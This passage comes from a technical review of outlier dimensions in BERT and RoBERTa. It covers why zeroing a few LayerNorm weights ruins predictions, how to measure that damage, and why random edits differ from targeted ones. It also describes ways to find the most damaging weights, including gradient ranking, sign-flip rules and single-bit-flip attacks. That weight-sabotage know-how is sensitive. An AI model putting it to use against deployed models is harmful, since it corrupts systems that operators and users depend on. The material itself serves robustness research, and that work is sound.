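They traced these values to the position embeddings that the model adds at the input. In BERT, coordinate 557 is an outlier in the embedding for the first position, which always holds a special start symbol, but not in the embeddings for any other position or for any word. Luo and colleagues think LayerNorm then spreads the pattern to the other tokens, since it applies the same scaling factors to every token. Coordinate 557 has the largest scaling factor in the first LayerNorm of each of the first three layers.

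Their second piece of evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a token's position from its vector. The outlier coordinates contributed more to its predictions than any others. But Luo and colleagues computed each contribution as the coordinate's value times the probe's weight, which favours large coordinates. The probe also had no bias term, so a large and nearly constant coordinate could have served as one without carrying any information about position. Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little between vectors.

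The strongest test was to train RoBERTa-base twice from scratch on Wikipedia, with and without position embeddings. The model with them developed an outlier at coordinate 81, and the model without them did not. But the second model barely learned the task, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the first, because without positions it could only treat a text as a bag of words. Outliers might therefore need position embeddings, or just a model that has learned to use context.

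Kovaleva and colleagues found evidence that the outliers do not originate at the input. They set the relevant weights to zero in BERT's word, position and segment embeddings, and in the LayerNorm that follows, but the later layers still produced abnormally large values. The trained layers can evidently create the outliers without a contribution from the position embeddings, although position may have played a part in how they first arose.

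### Why the coordinate numbers differ

For BERT-base, Luo and colleagues report coordinate 557, which is not one of the two that Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed. The two groups probably examined different copies of the model, since outlier positions vary between copies.

| Source | Model | What they examined | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base-uncased, from Hugging Face | LayerNorm weights | 308, 381 |
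| Puccetti and colleagues | BERT-base-uncased, from Hugging Face | LayerNorm weights and damage | 308, 381 |
| Puccetti and colleagues | a later retraining of BERT-base by Google | LayerNorm weights and damage | 218, 674 |
| Luo and colleagues | BERT-base, from Hugging Face | lowest value in each token vector | 557 |

Uncased models convert all text to lower case, while cased models keep the capitals. Luo and colleagues do not say which they used, but the simplest explanation for their coordinate 557 is that they used the cased model. The difference in method is probably not the reason, because for RoBERTa-base, token vectors lead to the same coordinates, 77 and 588, as weights and damage do.

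The specific coordinate number doesn't seem to matter. Luo and colleagues note that different random starting weights put the outliers in different places, as happened in their own RoBERTa. The distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, smaller models trained to imitate the originals, have outliers at the same coordinates as the originals.

### Word frequency

In any large text, a few tokens such as "the" and the full stop occur very often, while most of the vocabulary is rare. Puccetti and colleagues argue that this imbalance causes the outliers. They ran WikiText through BERT-base and compared the size of the outlier coordinates in each token's vector with the token's frequency in text like BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers, far higher than for random coordinates.

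For coordinate 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where zeroing it also does the most harm. Coordinate 308 has a strong correlation in the early layers, but zeroing it does the most harm in the late ones. RoBERTa also has one coordinate of each kind. So frequency may explain why the model depends on 381, but it is a much weaker explanation for 308.

Puccetti and colleagues tested for a cause by training three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They then fine-tuned each copy on MNLI and zeroed its outliers one at a time.

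| Training text | Intact accuracy | Accuracy with one outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 (coordinate 378), 78.8 (281) |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 (378) |
| A separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 75.8 (353), 74.4 (362) |

Making the frequencies more even reduced the worst loss from 12.7 points to 2.4. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the altered text also produced a worse model, which could account for part of the change. The same problem arose with the RoBERTa that had no position embeddings, but it is much milder here, since this model lost only about 3 points of accuracy.

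The second row fits the frequency account poorly. Separators are among the most common tokens, and this version of the text had roughly a tenth as many, yet zeroing the outlier caused a drop of 32 points instead of 13. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more heavily. That may be right, but the frequency account did not predict it.

They also tested models of proteins and of speech, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, and found no outliers. They did find outliers in a model that classifies images, and zeroing two coordinates lowered its accuracy on a task with 100 categories from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent. Images have no common or rare words, so if skewed data explains these outliers too, the skew would have to involve something broader than word frequency.

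Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found the opposite connection with frequency in models that predict the next token. They studied the last layer of eight such models, with 7 to 14 billion weights. In five of the eight, the outliers push the model towards common words. One of these, Pythia-12b, has 36 outlier coordinates. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent and raised the number of different tokens predicted across 50,000 texts from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers zeroed all the other coordinates instead, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" more than 15,000 times.

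In the output matrix, the vectors of common tokens tend to have matching values at the outlier coordinates, so the outliers add nearly the same amount to the scores of words like "the" in every context. When Pythia-12b correctly predicts "States", its outliers still push the prediction towards "the", but the other 5,084 coordinates outweigh them.

### Heads that leave a token unchanged

The third explanation is based on the fact that a head's attention shares must add up to one, so the head can't attend to nothing when it has no useful information to add. It can achieve almost the same result by putting nearly all its attention on an uninformative token whose value vector is close to zero. The residual connection then carries the original vector forward almost unchanged.

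Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort found this pattern in BERT-base-uncased in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). They fine-tuned the model on MNLI and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward output of layers 10 and 11. Over 97 per cent of these values occurred at separators, full stops and commas. In the attention head they examined, those tokens received most of the attention and had very small value vectors.

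Leaving a token unchanged in this way requires the chosen token's score to have a large lead over the others, because the softmax never gives any token exactly zero attention. With 128 tokens, a lead of 9.4 points leaves 1 per cent of the attention on the other 127. Reducing this to 0.1 per cent requires a lead of 11.7, and each tenfold reduction after that adds another 2.3 points.

LayerNorm makes such leads hard to produce because it shrinks any coordinate that dominates its vector. In the toy example above, the outlier of 20 becomes 16.2 after standardising. Raising it to 100 only brings it to 26.7, and no standardised value can exceed √767, or about 27.7. The previous layer's feed-forward network therefore has to produce enormous values to increase the standardised value slightly. Since the softmax never reaches zero, training keeps pushing these values higher. Bondarenko and colleagues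 conclude that the outliers should keep growing as long as training continues.

They tested this by replacing the softmax with a clipped version, which stretches the attention shares slightly and cuts them off at zero and one. In the best setting, any share below about 2.9 per cent becomes exactly zero, so a head can ignore a token without producing an extreme score. They then trained BERT-base from scratch with each version.

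| | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 735 | 20 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.49 | 4.41 |
| Perplexity after rounding to 8 bits | 1,294 | 4.55 |

This is the cleanest of the training experiments because both models had position embeddings and read the same text with the same word frequencies. Only one developed huge activations, and the other was no worse at its task. Position and frequency are therefore not enough to produce the outliers on their own. Something must also drive the model to produce extreme attention scores. A weaker setting that cut off only attention shares below 0.3 per cent left the largest activation at 688.

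The experiment leaves some questions about the 48 weights open. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted models that are easier to compress, so they measured activations and the effect of rounding, and did not zero any LayerNorm weights. They used the same published model as Kovaleva and colleagues, but found the most outliers in coordinate 180 rather than 308 or 381. They measured the vectors before the final LayerNorm of each layer, which contains the 48 weights.

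Findings also appear to conflict over which tokens are affected. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates in up to 95 per cent of tokens, not just at punctuation. LayerNorm's biases could explain this, since they add the same amount to every token. In layer 8, for example, coordinate 308 has a bias of 0.959, while the layer's biases average −0.033 with a standard deviation of 0.065. The coordinate may have a moderate offset at all tokens and a much larger spike at a few.

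Next-token models show something similar. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a single direction holds 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the models' middle layers, and connect this direction with tokens that absorb attention.

The three explanations are hard to separate because they apply to many of the same tokens. BERT's start symbol always comes first, occurs in every text and attracts attention. Separators and full stops are extremely common and also attract attention. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates correlate with both position and punctuation. A plausible combination is that heads must put unused attention somewhere, and most easily learn to put it on a token that has a fixed position or occurs almost everywhere.

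### How outliers emerge during training

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium with 8 layers and 512 coordinates on a collection of books, saving a copy every 2,000 steps. The LayerNorm weights stayed close to their starting values for about the first 50,000 steps. Then some of them began to move away from those values, and at about the same time the loss and the perplexity started to fall. By the end, one coordinate, number 417, met the three-standard-deviation threshold on both weights. The published BERT-medium has two such coordinates.

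The timing suggests that the outliers and the ability to predict words develop together, but it doesn't show that either causes the other. Puccetti and colleagues point out that both changes coincided with the end of warm-up, the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises. A change in the learning rate could have triggered both.

To follow a full-sized model through training, they took the saved copies from Google's later retraining of BERT-base, fine-tuned each on MNLI, and zeroed coordinates 218 and 674. Before step 80,000, the model hardly depended on these coordinates. After that, zeroing 218 did more and more damage until about step 1,000,000, by which time the intact model had reached 83.5 per cent on MNLI and was improving only slowly. Zeroing 674 alone did little harm at first, but that coordinate became important later.

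Steady growth over the first million steps fits the account of Bondarenko and colleagues, in which training keeps rewarding larger outliers. The second million steps fit it less well, because the damage fluctuated from copy to copy and accuracy without the outliers slowly recovered. The activations may have kept growing while the model became less dependent on them, but Puccetti and colleagues tracked accuracy, not the size of the activations.

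Pythia-12b first learned to favour common words without relying on outliers, and only later came to use a few outlier coordinates for this. At step 500, Macocco and colleagues found only one outlier in the last layer, yet the model already overused words such as "the", "that" and "and". Dozens of outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and zeroing them clearly lowered accuracy only after that.

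### What the wrong words reveal

The explanations lead to different expectations about the words that an edited model should choose.

If the outliers carry information about position, the edited model should lose information about word order and choose words that fit the topic but not the gap. A few of RoBERTa's errors look like this. In a passage about the Beatles that Kovaleva and colleagues tested, the edited model fills the gap in "number-[MASK] albums" with "million", which belongs in another gap in the same passage. But most of the errors, such as "dinner" in the description of *Ghostbusters*, do not fit the topic either. The edited RoBERTa also seems to lose more than word order, since its perplexity is about 2,600, while the RoBERTa that Luo and colleagues trained without positions had a perplexity of 354. This comparison is rough, because the model trained without positions learned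 to work without them, while the edited model lost its outliers all at once.

Puccetti and colleagues tested BERT-base on 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and found that zeroing the outliers made it predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often. This is the opposite of what should happen if the outliers make common words more likely, as they do in Pythia-12b. In that case, zeroing them should produce rarer and more varied words. RoBERTa behaved similarly and predicted its end-of-text marker especially often. That marker is also one of its answers in the *Ghostbusters* passage.

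Macocco and colleagues mention this contradiction and suggest that the type of model or the way of selecting outliers may be responsible. The choice of layers may also matter. Macocco and colleagues zeroed coordinates only in the last layer, where the effect on the scores is direct, and this removes a push towards common words. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them in every layer of BERT, where editing the last layer alone has little effect. Their edit may damage the model's information about the sentence, so that it predicts words that are likely in any sentence.

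The attention account leads to the same expectation as this second possibility. If heads can no longer put their unused attention on a separator, they mix in content from all over the text, and the vector at the hidden position becomes less specific. The 48-weight edit also leaves the output head's fixed bias for each token intact, and that bias has more influence when the evidence from the context is weaker. Without information about a sentence, a model achieves its lowest loss by predicting words according to how common they are, so training encourages such a default. No experiment has tested this whole chain in BERT, but each step is consistent with the edited model's predictions.

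This explanation also fits the grammatical errors. Puccetti and colleagues labelled the predictions by part of speech. When they zeroed both outliers, BERT-base filled an adjective's place with another adjective only 35 per cent of the time, with a noun 16 per cent and with a punctuation mark 10 per cent. Zeroing 381 alone increased nouns and punctuation, while zeroing 308 alone changed little. A comma is a poor guess where the sentence clearly needs an adjective, but a reasonable one without any information about the gap.

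This account explains the general shift towards common tokens better than it explains particular words. For example, BERT replaces "solid" with "yu", which is neither common nor related to the sentence. The edit seems to push some vectors into regions where the scores are nearly arbitrary. One could directly test whether unused attention causes the dependence by training BERT with the clipped softmax, then looking for coordinates whose LayerNorm weights can be zeroed with similar results. If unused attention is the cause, zeroing any pair of coordinates in that model should do much less harm.

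## How is fragility measured, and what does a random edit prove?

Most of the results so far use the rise in loss, which compares a model's predictions with the correct words. A researcher can also compare the edited model with the original, and the two comparisons can disagree. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls measures of correctness, such as loss, perplexity and accuracy, "capability metrics" and measures of how far a model has moved from the original "distance metrics".

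### Measures of change

Let pₜ be the intact model's probabilities at masked position t, qₜ the edited model's probabilities there, and T the number of masked positions. The definitions below follow Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*:

flip rate = share of positions where pₜ and qₜ have different top tokens

KL divergence = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

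total variation = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|

Here v runs over the vocabulary. Total variation is the share of probability that the edit moves from some tokens to others. KL divergence is the average change in each token's log probability, weighted by the token's probability under the intact model. Felicio wrote these formulas for next-token models, but they work equally well for masked models if the intact and edited models predict the same masked positions.

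Suppose a model fills the gaps in "She poured the tea into a ___" and "She stirred in some ___", where the correct words are "cup" and "milk". The probabilities are invented, and many other words share the remaining probability.

| | Intact model | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup (correct) / mug | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| milk (correct) / sugar | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.40 |
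| Correct top predictions | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Loss | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| Flip rate | | 0% | 100% |
| KL divergence | | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Edit A raises the loss by more than half without changing either top prediction. Edit B changes both top predictions but leaves the loss unchanged, because "milk" gains exactly what "cup" loses. Accuracy is the same in all three columns.

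The flip rate ignores how much the meaning changes, so replacing "cup" with "mug" counts the same as replacing it with "senate". Definitions of a flip also vary. Dutta and colleagues count only answers that change between right and wrong, so RoBERTa's switch from "1986" to an end-of-text marker in the *Ghostbusters* passage would not count. Counting every change of top token gives six flips out of six after the outlier edit and one out of six after the random edit.

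*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed label loyalty and probability loyalty, which measure how closely a compressed version of BERT imitates the original.

### From divergence to flips

The margin at a position is the gap in probability between its top two tokens. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the margin. Both margins in the table are 0.10, so a total variation of 0.05 could be enough to change the top token, but it doesn't guarantee a change, as edit A shows.

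KL divergence is harder to translate into flips. Within one model and one kind of text, flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, but researchers usually report KL as an average over tokens, and the same average can correspond to very different numbers of flips. For example, if 100 positions have an average KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1 when every position has a KL of 0.01, but only 0.01 when one position has a KL of 1 and the rest have zero.

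In school maths problems, models predict most tokens with near certainty, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. In ordinary text, the divergence is spread more evenly. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10 per cent. Across different models and texts, KL divergence was lower for the model with more flips in 10.8 per cent of pairs, and total variation was lower for that model in 1.3 per cent. Within one model and text, both measures almost always ranked the pair correctly.

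In Felicio's 802 altered copies of 19 next-token models, the flip rate was usually close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. This ratio may not hold for a 48-weight edit to BERT. Felicio links the ratio to changes that push the scores about equally in all directions, whereas zeroing BERT's outliers pushes predictions towards common tokens.

### When accuracy stays the same

Dutta and colleagues tested next-token models before and after quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven tasks changed by at most about 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong.

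The switches nearly cancelled out because the models' wrong answers had smaller margins. In Llama2-70b, the average margin on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones, some of which became right.

The way researchers calculate accuracy can also hide damage. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, flipped one bit at a time in three next-token models, choosing 64 bits with each of five methods. With one method, AttentionBreaker, 61 of the 64 flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 1,000 or more, but 63 reduced its MMLU accuracy by less than half.

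A model reduced to guessing among the four options would also have lost just under half of its accuracy, because guessing scores 25 per cent and the intact model scored only 47.1 per cent. For 60 of the 64 bits, at least 90 per cent of the model's top predictions were not one of the four answer letters. The accuracy scores must therefore come from ranking the four letters against each other, regardless of which token the model ranked first.

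Wang and colleagues also measured output string dominance, the share of inputs that receive the model's most common answer. Another selection method found at least 14 bits in Llama-2-7B that made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, while accuracy fell by less than a tenth. In Mistral-7B, the same method found at least 31 bits that reduced accuracy by half or more without making any answer dominant. A similar measure for masked models could be the share of gaps filled with the same token, which would help to detect the drift towards common tokens after an outlier edit.

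### Scoring implausible words

None of these measures shows whether a wrong word fits the sentence. One way to test this is to compare the probabilities of suitable and unsuitable words. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) makes this comparison for intact BERT models, using sentences from psychology experiments. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing something. The expected word is "lipstick", and the unsuitable ones are "mascara" and "bracelet".

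A model passes the item if it gives "lipstick" a higher probability than both alternatives, which would happen a third of the time by chance. In such items, people give the expected word about 74 per cent of the time and almost never give either alternative. Ettinger used 34 items.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the expected word | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Prefers it by more than 0.01 in probability | 44.1% | 58.8% |
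| Expected word is the top prediction | 23.5% | 35.3% |

An edited BERT-base that failed a quarter of these items would be no worse than the original. Measuring an edit's effect therefore requires testing both models on the same items and counting how many only the original passes and how many only the edited model passes. Each item accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the score, so this set can reliably detect only a large decline.

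Intact models also make errors that look like damage. In one prompt, snow has piled up on the drive and a father hands his son something. BERT-large's top five predictions include "letter", "gun" and "blanket", but nothing for clearing snow. After "A robin is not a", its top predictions are "robin" and "bird". Without an unedited baseline, an experimenter could easily blame such answers on the edit.

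Another of Ettinger's tests compares the same word in two contexts. "Served" fits "which customer the waitress had ___" but not "which waitress the customer had ___". BERT-base gave the word a higher probability in the suitable context in 75.0 per cent of items, where chance would give 50. This design would work well for testing outlier edits, which make common words more likely in general, because a general increase in the word's probability does not favour either context.

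### Counting the weights

Fragility can also mean the smallest number of weights that must change to alter a prediction. This measure needs a limit on the size of the changes. Without a limit, changing one weight is always enough in BERT, because the output head adds a learned bias to each token's score. Raising the bias for "senate" far enough would make that word the top prediction at every masked position.

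If an edit can only set weights to zero, finding the smallest number of weights that severely damages the model requires a search. BERT-base has about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of weights, far too many to test. A successful edit therefore gives only an upper limit on that number. The 48-weight result shows that 48 are enough to damage BERT-base severely, but fewer might also be enough.

The number also depends on what counts as failure. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) defines failure as a perplexity above 100. By that standard, BERT-base does not fail when it loses its 48 outlier weights, because its perplexity is 93. A fixed threshold is useful for comparing many trials, but it can exclude serious damage just below it.

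### What a random control must match

A fair random control differs from the targeted edit only in the property under test. If that property is the position of the outliers, the control should match the targeted edit in four respects:

- **Number of weights.** Zeroing more weights generally does more damage, so both edits should change equally many.
- **Component.** About 98 per cent of 48-weight draws from the whole of BERT-base would miss LayerNorm, so harmless draws could simply mean that other kinds of weight matter less.
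- **Layer.** The same coordinate can matter much more in one layer than in another, so the control should cover the same layers.
- **Size of change.** Zeroing 48 matrix weights of 0.04 each, for example, gives an L₂ distance of only 0.28, against about 4.0 for an average pair of LayerNorm coordinates.

Kovaleva and colleagues matched all of these except the size of the change, which was similar. In another control, they zeroed 24 scaling factors and their biases at scattered positions, and the loss again barely changed, reaching 2.32.

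Matching the size exactly is difficult because few other coordinates have such extreme weights. An experimenter could instead add the same changes δ to ordinary LayerNorm weights. This would keep the L₂ distance the same but would not set those weights to zero, so it would test the effect of a change of that size, not the effect of losing a coordinate.

### What a thousand harmless draws prove

Suppose an experimenter doesn't know about the 48 critical weights in BERT-base and draws 48 weights from all 110 million. The chance that the draw includes at least one critical weight is about

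48 × 48 / 110,000,000 ≈ 0.00002

or 2 in 100,000. Even after 1,000 draws, the chance of having included any critical weight is only about 2 per cent. It would take about 33,000 draws to reach an even chance.

A random edit that included one critical weight would probably not reveal the problem either, since zeroing eight critical weights in the last two layers raised the loss by only 0.37. The chance of drawing all 48 critical weights together is about 1 in 10³²⁵. We should therefore expect a thousand random edits to be harmless even in a model that a targeted edit can ruin.

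If N independent random edits produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 edits, that limit is about 3 in 1,000. It applies only to edits drawn in the same way, so it does not cover an attacker, who can choose the edit.

An average can also hide failures that occurred. Kovaleva and colleagues excluded the outliers from their random draws and reported only the average. If they had allowed the outliers, about 5 in 1,000 random pairs would have included coordinate 308 or 381, but the average loss would have increased by only about 0.003. Publishing the worst result and the full spread would reveal these cases.

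### Rare failures under random bit flips

Liu and Chen reported individual trials for OPT-125M, a next-token model slightly larger than BERT-base. They stored the weights of its large matrices as 8-bit integers and gave every bit a 3-in-10,000 chance of flipping. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

Averaging the losses could make these results look like mild damage. If 474 trials had a loss of 3.4 and 26 had a loss of 5.0, for example, the average would be 3.48. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 33, compared with 30 for a loss of 3.4.

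A small experiment could miss the failures altogether. At a failure rate of 5.2 per cent, 20 trials would show no failure about a third of the time. Liu and Chen found rarer failures in some larger models. In Llama-2-7B, only 1 trial in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, with a perplexity of 934. At that rate, 100 trials would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. They saw no failures in 1,000 trials with their own defence, but caution that this does not guarantee zero risk.

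Each trial could flip up to about 300,000 of the billion bits in a model with 125 million 8-bit weights. But when Liu and Chen traced some of the failures, they found single bits that could each cause a collapse.

In the traced cases, the critical bits belonged to weights that multiply coordinate 706. Its values reach about 6, while surrounding coordinates mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error therefore has about 30 times as much effect there as at a coordinate with a value of 0.2. This resembles BERT's dependence on outlier dimensions, although Liu and Chen did not flip any LayerNorm bits.

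### Five per cent at random, one per cent by choice

*Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, EACL 2026) compared random and targeted deletion of weights in next-token models. In a Qwen2.5 model that answered geography questions, zeroing a random 5 per cent of the weights had little effect on accuracy, but zeroing a targeted 1 per cent could reduce it to below chance.

These edits also change far more weights than those in the BERT experiments. In a model with 7 billion weights, 1 per cent is 70 million, more than half of the weights in BERT-base. The result supports the general difference between random and targeted edits, but it doesn't show that changing a few dozen weights would be enough in these models.

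Dai and colleagues chose the weights with a sensitivity measure called first-order local influence, or FI. For one weight ω and one input, it is

FI = (∂f/∂ω)² / Σᵧ P(y) · (∂ log P(y)/∂ω)²

where f is the negative log probability of the model's predicted answer and y runs over the possible answers. The top of the fraction measures how quickly the predicted answer's log probability changes, and the bottom measures how quickly the whole distribution changes. A high value therefore means that the weight's effect is concentrated on the predicted answer.

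Dai and colleagues consider it an advantage that FI does not depend on the scale of the weights. But this also means FI does not measure how strong a weight's effect is overall. If one weight changes every log probability ten times as quickly as another, both have the same FI. Only an experiment can show how much damage zeroing each one does.

The results for longer answers also depend on the measure. Randomly deleting 6 per cent of Llama2-13B's weights lowered its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, only from 0.43 to 0.41. But its answers changed noticeably, scoring 0.59 for word overlap with the original answers, where identical answers score 1.

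The difference between deleting weights chosen by FI and deleting random ones also varied between models. With 6 per cent of the weights removed, Llama2-13B's win rate was 0.38 after the FI-based deletion and 0.41 after the random one. Qwen2-7B's win rate fell from 0.41 to 0.03 after the FI-based deletion and to 0.35 after the random one.

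## How are the most damaging weights found?

Testing every possible edit would take far too long, so experimenters give every weight θᵢ a score and edit the weights with the most extreme scores. The sensitivity measure that Dai and colleagues used is one of several scoring rules. The rules in this section are used to find weights that damage a model in general when edited, not edits that change one chosen prediction.

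Some rules need only the stored weights. Others need a forward pass, in which the model processes a text. Some of these also need a backward pass, which computes the gradient gᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes as weight θᵢ changes.

| Rule | Score of a weight | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | its distance from zero | the weights alone |
| Activation spike | the size of the activation it produces | some text and a forward pass |
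| Gradient | the size of gᵢ | text with the correct words, a forward and a backward pass |
| Gradient and size | the size of θᵢ · gᵢ, or a variant | usually the same as for the gradient |

### The steepest small edit

The gradient rule has the clearest mathematical basis. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the edit of a given size that raises the loss most. If the edit δ is small, the change in loss is close to a simple sum:

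L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ g · δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

They maximise this sum over edits that have a fixed size r and change at most k weights. If size is measured by Euclidean length (the L₂ norm), the solution takes two steps.

First, suppose we have already chosen a set S of k weights. Write g_S for the gradients of those weights and ‖g_S‖ for their Euclidean length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

g · δ ≤ r · ‖g_S‖

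and the two sides are equal only when δ points in the same direction as g_S. The best edit therefore moves each weight in proportion to its gradient:

δᵢ = r · gᵢ / ‖g_S‖ for weights in S, and 0 for all others

Second, we choose S to make ‖g_S‖ as large as possible, which means taking the k weights with the largest gradients, ignoring their signs.

For example, suppose four weights have gradients 3, −4, 1 and 0, with r = 0.1 and k = 2. The rule picks the first two weights, whose gradients form a vector of length 5, and moves them by 0.06 and −0.08. The estimated rise in loss is 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.50. Changing all four weights would increase the estimated rise only to 0.51, so limiting the number of weights makes little difference when a few gradients are much larger than the rest.

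A random edit usually does much less damage than the steepest edit of the same length. If δ has length r and a random direction, the estimated change in loss is r · ‖g‖ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between δ and the gradient g. In a space with n dimensions, cos² φ averages 1/n, so the typical size of the change is r · ‖g‖ / √n. For BERT-base, with n = 110 million, √n is about 10,500, so the steepest edit changes the estimated loss about ten thousand times as much as a typical random edit. Random edits are also as likely to lower the estimated loss as to raise it.

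That figure compares edits that may change every weight. For a sparse edit, the advantage depends on how concentrated the gradient is. If all 110 million gradient entries were the same size, choosing the best direction for 48 weights would beat a random edit of the same length by a factor of only √48, or about 7. If 48 weights held nearly all of the gradient's length, the factor would be close to 10,500.

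Sun and colleagues tested the theory by making 10,000 random edits of length 0.0005 to a language model. In 99.5 per cent of trials, the loss changed by less than 0.00007. The gradient-based edit of the same length had an estimated effect of 0.044, more than 400 times as much. The random edits changed the loss somewhat more than the theory predicted (0.00007 rather than 0.000025), perhaps because the estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss.

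They also compared random and gradient-based edits to just 100 weights. Here the limit was on how far each weight could move, so the best edit moves every chosen weight by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. The table gives the score after a random edit, then after a gradient-based one.

| Task | Unedited score | Each weight moved by 0.1 | Moved by 1 | Moved by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
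| Translation (BLEU) | 35.3 | unchanged / 31.7 | 35.3 / 0.0 | 11.6 / 0.0 |
| Image classification (accuracy) | 72.5 | unchanged / 67.5 | unchanged / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Sentence parsing (accuracy) | 87.3 | unchanged / 11.0 | 87.1 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 0.0 |
| Next-word prediction (log perplexity) | 4.25 | unchanged / unchanged | unchanged / unchanged | unchanged / unchanged |

BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. The translation model was a Transformer, the same general architecture as BERT. Moving 100 well-chosen weights by 1 destroyed its translations, while moving 100 random weights by the same amount had almost no effect. The next-word model was an LSTM, an older type of network, and neither kind of edit affected it much until each weight moved by 100.

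When Sun and colleagues applied the gradient rule to one component at a time, normalisation layers were the most sensitive, including LayerNorm in the Transformer. Embeddings and attention layers were relatively robust. This agrees with the results in BERT, although Sun and colleagues shifted ten weights by 0.2 each instead of setting them to zero.

### Why the estimate fails for large edits

The estimate g · δ assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate. Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting edit is close to the best possible one when r is small and the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) around the trained weights. Zeroing a large weight, however, is a large step. For example, it moves BERT-base's largest scaling factor in layer 11 from 1.671 to zero.

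A better approximation for a single weight adds the curvature Hᵢᵢ, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes:

change in loss ≈ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Hᵢᵢδᵢ²

Setting δᵢ = −θᵢ gives the effect of zeroing the weight, and δᵢ = −2θᵢ gives the effect of flipping its sign:

zeroing: −θᵢgᵢ + ½ Hᵢᵢθᵢ²

sign flip: −2θᵢgᵢ + 2 Hᵢᵢθᵢ²

Training lowers the loss until most gradients are close to zero. The first term then nearly disappears, so the damage depends mostly on the curvature term, which the gradient rule leaves out. Three invented weights show how each simple rule can go wrong.

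| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.6 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Curvature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in loss when zeroed | +0.64 | −0.004 | 0 |

Only weight A matters, but ranking the weights by gradient, or by gradient times size, selects B. Ranking them by size alone selects C, which the model does not use.

Even the formula with curvature scores weights one at a time, so adding up its scores misses the extra damage that can occur when edits interact. In BERT-base, zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 together raises the loss by nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

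### Size and sign flips

The curvature formula gives the size rule some support. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, note that if gradients are near zero and curvature is similar across a layer, flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage. Their rule therefore ranks weights by size and flips the signs of the top few, without running the model.

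The damage also depends on where the weight is in the network. In ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier whose largest weights are in its late layers, flipping the largest weight reduced accuracy by only 0.13 per cent. Flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9 per cent. Galil and colleagues suggest that an early error does more harm because every later layer processes it.

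They also tested a second rule that adds gradient information:

score = |θᵢ| + |θᵢgᵢ + ½ θᵢ²gᵢ²|

This rule uses the square of the gradient in place of the curvature, which would take a lot of computation. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, but no real text. It takes the gradient of the sum of the model's outputs on random tokens, not of the loss.

The table shows how many sign flips each rule needed in three next-token models, and what share of their original accuracy the models lost on a test of 50 maths problems.

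| Model | Intact accuracy | Layers searched | Chosen by size | Chosen by size and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | first five | 2 flips: 100% lost | 4 flips: 100% lost |
| | | all | 7 flips: 100% lost | 100 flips: under 90% lost |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | first five | 30 flips: 2% lost | 28 flips: 95% lost |
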